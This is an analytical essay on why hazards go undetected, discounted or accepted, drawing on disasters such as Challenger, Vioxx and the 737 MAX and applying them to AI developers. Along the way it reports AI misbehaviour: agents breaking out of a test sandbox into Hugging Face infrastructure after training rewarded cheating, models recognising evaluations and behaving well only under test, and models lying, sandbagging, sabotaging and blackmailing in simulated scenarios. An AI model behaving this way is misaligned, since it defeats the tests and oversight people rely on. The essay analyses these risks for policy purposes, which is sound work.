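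The shelved release is the best example here of a heeded hazard, because OpenAI found the problem in testing and changed its plans before the public could use the model. The August pause is more mixed, because OpenAI heeded the danger of another break-in only after staff had failed to act on signs of the first. Neither decision is strong evidence of OpenAI's heed rate, because outsiders rarely hear about dismissed warnings that had no consequences. A model that ignores its limits is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about sales.

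Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development.

This is an advance statement about accepted risk. Under the old pledge, a *b* above *t* was supposed to be enough to stop Anthropic. Now it is enough only if Anthropic is well ahead. The condition makes sense if a pause would let a less careful company build the same thing first. Suppose a developer believes its next model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival's would have a 4 percent chance if the rival got there first. The developer might then reduce the total risk by going ahead. But the rival may believe the same thing with the figures reversed, in which case both go ahead and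 each accepts a risk it considers serious.

The rule is not itself an accepted risk, because Anthropic might never face the choice, or might pause anyway. But it is a written indication of what would and would not make the company stop, which is missing for most of the older disasters. It bases that decision on the position of competitors rather than on a probability of disaster.

### Drift or learning

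*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. It identifies four mechanisms in the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who asks for caution. People treat earlier successes as proof of safety. Information about hazards gets stuck in one part of an organisation. Regulators and other overseers lose their independence. The paper finds all four in AI development, where companies race each other, rely on past deployments and test scores, separate their safety researchers from the people who decide on launches, and write the rules they have to follow.

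The Hugging Face incident fits the third mechanism very well. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but in July the leaders did not understand it. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident under the second mechanism instead. This is less convincing, since there is no sign that anyone let the test continue because earlier tests had gone well. There is also little direct evidence of production pressure. OpenAI restarted the tests about a day after rebuilding the server, which could mean that staff were in a hurry or that they trusted the repair. METR's independent oversight was limited to what OpenAI allowed it to investigate.

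Barkett and colleagues admit that their three historical cases cannot show how often these mechanisms lead to disaster. They also say that their evidence from AI companies, such as departures of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies, is equally consistent with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They accept that AI developers think about these dangers more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

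They propose a partial test. A company that is learning should change its policies in response to new information about safety, while the policies of one that is normalising deviance should become more permissive and change in response to competition. The 2026 revisions show signs of both. After the July incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model, OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory when models as capable as Sol use tools in tests or training. It also told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both changes followed a safety failure and made the rules stricter, so they look like learning. Anthropic's new condition for pausing refers to competitors and makes the rule more permissive, so by this test it looks like normalisation.

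But the test leaves out accepted risk. Normalisation happens without people noticing, whereas Anthropic openly wrote down a condition under which it might continue without adequate safeguards. That is closer to the deliberate weighing of costs and benefits that Barkett and colleagues reject as an explanation of the older disasters. OpenAI's release of Astra does not look like unnoticed drift either, because the company had already given the model its highest warning. Barkett and colleagues' theory is a better explanation of the June decision to let the test run than of these two decisions.

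### Were the hazards already known?

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) claims that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Fukushima and Challenger were "well-known beforehand", and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. On this view, nearly every disaster came from a risk that was discounted or accepted, and AI developers should expect the same.

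One example is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would badly damage its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money. The managers discounted the risk if they believed the new assumptions, but accepted it if they made the change to get rid of an unwelcome result.

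Kroll and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate organisational failures, so the cases cannot show that nearly all disasters are of this kind. The launch of thalidomide was not, and Japanese courts have disagreed about whether Fukushima was. Kroll and colleagues also emphasise that accidents can result from unforeseen interactions between parts that all work correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the hazards being well known, unless "hazard" means something broad, such as a reactor running out of control.

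One of the AI cases is arguably an undetected risk. An American healthcare company built a model to choose patients for extra care, and used each patient's past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers worried about bias but did not see that using costs would cause it. As with the chemical accidents, the classification depends on whether published knowledge about unequal spending counts as evidence the company had.

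Kroll and colleagues also argue that harm comes from whole systems of people, organisations and software, not from AI as such, and that worrying about hypothetical future inventions distracts from systems already in use. Much of the Hugging Face record supports them. The sandbox had flaws, nobody had turned on the monitors, and a warning did not reach the right people. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

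The model still made a difference, since the unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion even though GPT-5.6 Sol took the same test. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training had rewarded them for it. An investigator would need to examine both the model and the organisation to find this cause and the advice of 27 June.

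A developer probably also has to think about hypothetical systems, because it must decide whether to build a more capable model before training it, when the model's hazards are still hypothetical. If nobody tries to estimate the danger beforehand, *e* will be low only because nobody looked, as it was at Grünenthal in 1957.

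## What the frequencies imply for AI interventions

Most of the disasters described so far came with a warning, and specialists already knew about the hazards behind nearly all of the chemical and structural accidents in the surveys. This may mean that anyone hoping to prevent the release of a dangerous AI system should concentrate on how developers make decisions and what they gain from them before working on better tests. Whether it does also depends on how often people act on warnings, which can't be learned from a count of disasters, and on whether AI developers will go wrong in the same ways as NASA or Merck.

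### Detection and decisions together

Of 100 hypothetical future disasters, suppose 15 would be undetected, 65 discounted and 20 accepted. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the assumptions behind the tempting argument. If better tests found half of the undetected hazards, or 7.5, and decision-makers heeded only one in five detected hazards, the tests would avert 1.5 disasters. A reform of decision-making that removed 30 percent of discounting would avert 19.5, or 13 times as many.

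If the shares are instead 60 undetected, 25 discounted and 15 accepted, better tests avert 6 disasters and the reform averts 7.5, so neither has much advantage over the other. Doing both averts 20.7, about 50% more than the combined 13.5 from doing each separately.

| Disasters averted | Shares of 15, 65 and 20 | Shares of 60, 25 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests alone | 1.5 | 6 |
| Decision reform alone | 19.5 | 7.5 |
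| Both | 22.8 | 20.7 |

The extra comes from the hazards that only the new tests find. Without the reform, deciders ignore 80 percent of them. If the reform removes 30 percent of that neglect, they ignore 56 percent and heed 44 percent, so the same tests avert 13.2 disasters instead of 6. In general, if tests find a share *f* of *U* undetected hazards, the heed rate is *h*, and the reform removes a share *r* of *D* discounted cases, then

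disasters averted = *fU* × [1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)] + *rD*

The 44 percent figure is slightly too high because it was calculated as if all ignored warnings were discounted. Decision-makers would believe some of the new warnings and go ahead anyway, and a reform aimed at disbelief would not stop them. If ignored warnings split 25 to 15 between discounting and acceptance, the heed rate would rise only to 35 percent, and both measures together would avert 18 disasters.

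The assumed heed rate of one in five matters more. With the second set of shares, better tests alone would avert more disasters than the reform once the heed rate exceeds 25 percent. At 95 percent, as in the careful world imagined earlier, they would avert 28.5. With the first set of shares, better tests would avert fewer disasters than the reform even if deciders heeded every detected hazard, because tests could avert at most 7.5. So the argument for putting decisions first is safe only if undetected hazards will be a small share of the total, or if developers ignore most of the hazards they detect.

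Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a flashlight to see the slime and a heat-lamp to melt it safely. They also need the restraint to stand still until they have melted it, because a brighter flashlight does little for explorers who won't stop.

The calculation doesn't include the heat-lamp, but the heat-lamp probably affects the heed rate. William LeMessurier could act on his worrying findings partly because welders could strengthen the joints of a finished tower. A developer that discovers a misaligned model and has no way to correct it can only scrap or restrict it, so the developer has much more to lose by believing the warning.

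### Whether history's shares carry over

Unlike an O-ring, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested, if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families and found that the ability to detect tests increased predictably with model size.

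*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one random prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result does not show that any model behaved worse when it identified a prompt as deployment. The probe may also have picked up differences in style that had no effect on behaviour.

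Even so, a model's ability to recognise tests makes a good result less reassuring. If a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and passes all the safe ones, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 0.4 percent. If half of the dangerous models would recognise the test and behave well, a pass lowers it only to 1.2 percent. With *t* at 1 percent, the model looks acceptable at the lower figure and too risky at the higher one. A careful analyst in 2026 would have read the research and considered the higher figure. A developer who still relied on the lower one would be discounting the risk, although it would look undetected to anyone who saw only the test result.

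Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not show that the model has detected a test, because the model may not write this down. Probes revealed this problem and may also help with it, because they could recover some of what the text leaves out. If models do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot follow, more hazards will go undetected.

There are two further reasons to expect more undetected cases with AI than in older industries. AI developers set up a training process and then have to experiment on the result to find out what it does, whereas engineers design a bridge part by part from principles they understand. Mistakes may also be harder to learn from. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, but nobody could shut down an AI system that had copied itself onto unknown computers.

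But few hazards have had as much advance publicity as misalignment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might efficiently pursue a purpose its makers had specified badly. By 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and governments including those of the United States, China and Britain had acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that leading developers, in their own safety policies, describe risks from AI systems that conduct AI research.

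These warnings are like an entry in a chemical handbook, which names a hazard without showing that a particular plant has it. Similarly, a developer can describe misalignment in its safety policy without having evidence that the model it is about to release is misaligned. After an AI disaster, investigators will almost certainly find an earlier paper on the general hazard, but the share of *undetected* risks, as defined here, could still be large.

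More evidence about particular models may also lead to more discounting. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes models that lied, hid their abilities, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. It warns that these findings are easy to misread, because researchers set up the conflicts and temptations deliberately. A manager who wants to launch can therefore discount the findings by objecting that the scenario was artificial. The objection is easier to believe because it is partly right, as was Merck's claim that naproxen protected the heart.

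AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in that they can quickly withdraw a model that runs on computers they control. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update within four days of launch. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends preserving this ability to correct a bad deployment. A developer gives it up by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can keep a copy.

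### Why anyone would release a misaligned system

Developers would normally have trouble selling a badly misaligned product, such as a household robot that kept killing its owners' cats, and would fix it or give up. Joseph Carlsmith's account of why developers might still deploy misaligned systems therefore focuses on those that seem useful and well behaved in testing. The danger depends on such systems being much easier to build than ones that stay safe in every situation they meet, which Carlsmith thought somewhat less likely than not when he published the argument in 2021.

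If they are much easier to build, a developer's decision to release one depends on what its leaders believe about the system's alignment and what they stand to gain or lose. His argument therefore covers undetected, discounted and accepted risk. A system that seeks influence over the world has a reason to behave well until its developer deploys it, which could leave the risk undetected. Some leaders will be overconfident about ambiguous evidence and discount the risk. Others will suspect the system is unsafe but accept the risk for profit or military advantage, or because the system could design a vaccine during a pandemic.

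The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies can build such a system and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. That company will probably be unusually optimistic about the evidence or unusually tolerant of danger. NASA was the only operator of the shuttle, so its ordinary habits determined the risk. With many AI developers, the habits of the least careful one may matter most, so a high average rate of heeding warnings would provide little reassurance.

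Even people who care about humanity may accept a risk to it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a hypothetical person deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, which they think has a 1 percent chance of threatening humanity. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their own career, the expected loss from deploying the model is one-tenth of a career. They go ahead if calling off the project would damage their career by more than that. They have a stronger reason to do so if they think a competitor will release something similar anyway.

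This example may be too pessimistic about developers. An AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it, and commercial failures are also expensive. The two MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, and regulation and lawsuits have kept them from abandoning safety. But competition could increase the share of disasters caused by accepted risk. If it moved 20 of the 65 discounted cases in the first calculation into the accepted class, a reform that prevented 30 percent of discounted cases would avert 13.5 disasters instead of 19.5, while a change in incentives that prevented 30 percent of accepted cases would avert 12 instead of 6.

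Carlsmith argues that small accidents may not frighten developers into preventing a large one, as some people hope, because a developer may correct the behaviour it saw without correcting the cause. For example, training a model not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also make fewer obvious mistakes, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows. Managers who treat near misses as successes would find a long period without incidents even more reassuring.

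### Better tests, and the power to refuse

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes different remedies for different causes, and these roughly fit the three classes. Technical research on AI systems that deceive or escape control mostly addresses undetected risk. Audits and a better safety culture, proposed for failures inside organisations, mostly address discounted risk. Regulation and international coordination, proposed for races between developers, mostly address accepted risk.

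For undetected risk, the main tools are evaluations, which test what a model does, and interpretability, which examines how it works inside. The closest historical precedent is the drug law that Congress passed in October 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. The FDA's Frances Kelsey had delayed thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Under the new law, a company couldn't sell a drug until the FDA approved it, and approval required controlled trials showing that the drug worked. Companies also had to report side effects.

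Congress had therefore made drug risks more likely to be both detected and heeded. Trial results were much more likely to change a decision when a regulator could reject the drug because of them. The law did not eliminate drug disasters, but it helps explain why the evidence about Vioxx was so much better than the evidence about thalidomide, since Merck had to give the FDA trial data before it could sell Vioxx.

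Vioxx also showed that the FDA had too little power after a drug's launch. It could veto the drug beforehand, when the evidence was reassuring, but it later needed about two years to get a warning about the VIGOR results onto the label. The agency could not order label changes or require new safety studies of drugs already on sale until Congress gave it those powers in 2007. Nobody knows how many disasters the 1962 law prevented, because a drug that never reaches the market has no victims to count. Longer trials also delay good medicines, and the resulting deaths are just as hard to count.

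An equivalent law for AI would need to apply before a product launches, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. It would also need to cover continued use, since a model may meet situations that its tests did not include. A regulator could not rely on repeating a developer's standard tests if the models had learned to recognise them.

### Getting a warning believed

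When managers have a warning but don't believe it, one simple remedy is to require a written reply. The early memos about the shuttle's booster joint apparently never got one. A useful reply would state which evidence the manager rejected, why, and what would change their mind. Writing it might expose a weak argument, and the record would help later investigators tell whether the manager had discounted the risk or accepted it. But companies worried about juries may not want such a document to exist, so the rule might need to include legal protection for candid answers.

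A developer can also set a threshold in advance and promise to stop if a test result exceeds it. This prevents managers from choosing the standard after they know which result would delay the launch. But the promise is weak if the people who made it can waive it, as Lawrence Mulloy did with his launch constraint on the shuttle, or rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Thresholds are more credible when someone outside the project must approve exceptions.

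NASA's attempt to reform itself after Challenger is the best-documented test of such measures. NASA redesigned the booster joint whose failure had killed the crew, and no booster joint failed again. It also reorganised its management and appointed new directors at three of its centres. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* describes how the agency's culture and many of its practices survived these changes. NASA still had the habit of getting used to damage, which by the time of the Columbia accident involved foam.

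NASA officials objected that, since Challenger, even junior employees had been able to raise concerns in preflight reviews that could halt a launch, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. NASA also claimed that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that this "did not reflect reality". The right to halt a launch did not help the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, because the shuttle was already in orbit and they needed someone to approve their request.

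The accident record is too sparse to show how much the reforms helped. NASA lost one shuttle on the program's 25th flight and another on its 113th. If the two losses had fallen at random among those 113 flights, there would have been about a 40 percent chance of at least one in the first 25, so the longer gap before the second loss is only weak evidence of improvement. The investigators' evidence about how managers handled the foam is more informative than the timing of the two losses.

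Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence in safety that rested only on "renewed post-accident vigilance" and wanted an independent engineering authority. NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply fully with the Board's recommendations (PBS, 2003). The Board also doubted that Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to fly safely. Even an independent engineer who can block a launch cannot remove the pressure on a programme that has promised more than it can afford.

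After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to fix independent review in aviation. A December 2020 law required aircraft makers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also had to approve each employee who did certification work on its behalf, and managers who interfered with that work faced penalties. These rules address specific failures in the MAX case, where Boeing's representatives knew about the ten-second reaction and the FAA apparently did not.

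The results so far are mixed. Experts appointed under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised to protect these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them. They also found that senior managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing fault, so better disclosure of the design would not have prevented it. Crashes caused by an airliner's design are so rare that even ten years without one would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

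In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine AI developers as well as their models. Auditors would see private records, interview staff and check how a company makes safety decisions. This access would suit discounted risk, since an auditor who only tested the model could miss a warning memo that nobody answered. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry.

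The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second would make auditors less dependent on what a company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. OpenAI limited the scope of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which shows why auditors need access. They also need someone to act on their findings. If they can only publish a report, decision-makers can discount it like any other warning.

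### Changing what developers stand to lose

Better evidence will not stop a developer that already believes its system is dangerous. Such a developer may even be more willing to launch once the system has become somewhat safer. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough that its developer is tempted to launch it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

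Suppose a developer would make $2 billion from a successful release, but a disaster would wipe out its entire $8 billion value and cost other people $800 billion. If the developer cares only about money, it will release the system when the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. The limit should be about 0.25 percent if everyone's losses count and the $2 billion is the only benefit. Suppose safety researchers then reduce the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 percent. The developer would not have released the system at 30 percent, but it does at 10 percent, so the research has raised the actual risk from roughly zero to 10 percent.

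Liability can help when a company has enough money to pay for the harm. It cannot help when a company has only $8 billion, because the company loses all of it whether a court orders it to pay $10 billion or $800 billion. Lawsuits also tend to come late, and Johns-Manville went on exposing workers to asbestos for decades after settling some. Required insurance could make the developer pay for more of the risk in advance, if an insurer could estimate it.

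Licensing does not depend on the company's wealth. A regulator could refuse any release with a risk above 0.25 percent, even if the developer would accept 20 percent. Carlsmith, writing for himself and not for Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for making it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that a system meets clear standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight. The 1962 drug law is some evidence that a government can impose such a veto on a competitive industry. But a regulator with poor evidence can approve an unsafe product, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX.

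A national regulator also cannot stop a company in another country. People often describe the resulting race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be less hopeless. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, a risk that may far outweigh the benefit of winning. Each side then does best by matching the other, so both could keep going slowly if each trusted the other to do so.

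If rival governments agreed to wait, each would need a way to check what the other was doing. The agreement would also be hard to keep if one government believed the chance of extinction was 1 percent rather than 50 percent. That government would want to rush even if its rival waited, and it would not think it was accepting a serious risk. Inspectors and penalties might restrain it, but so might convincing evidence that AI systems were dangerous, which is a reason to keep working on tests even when the immediate problem is competition.
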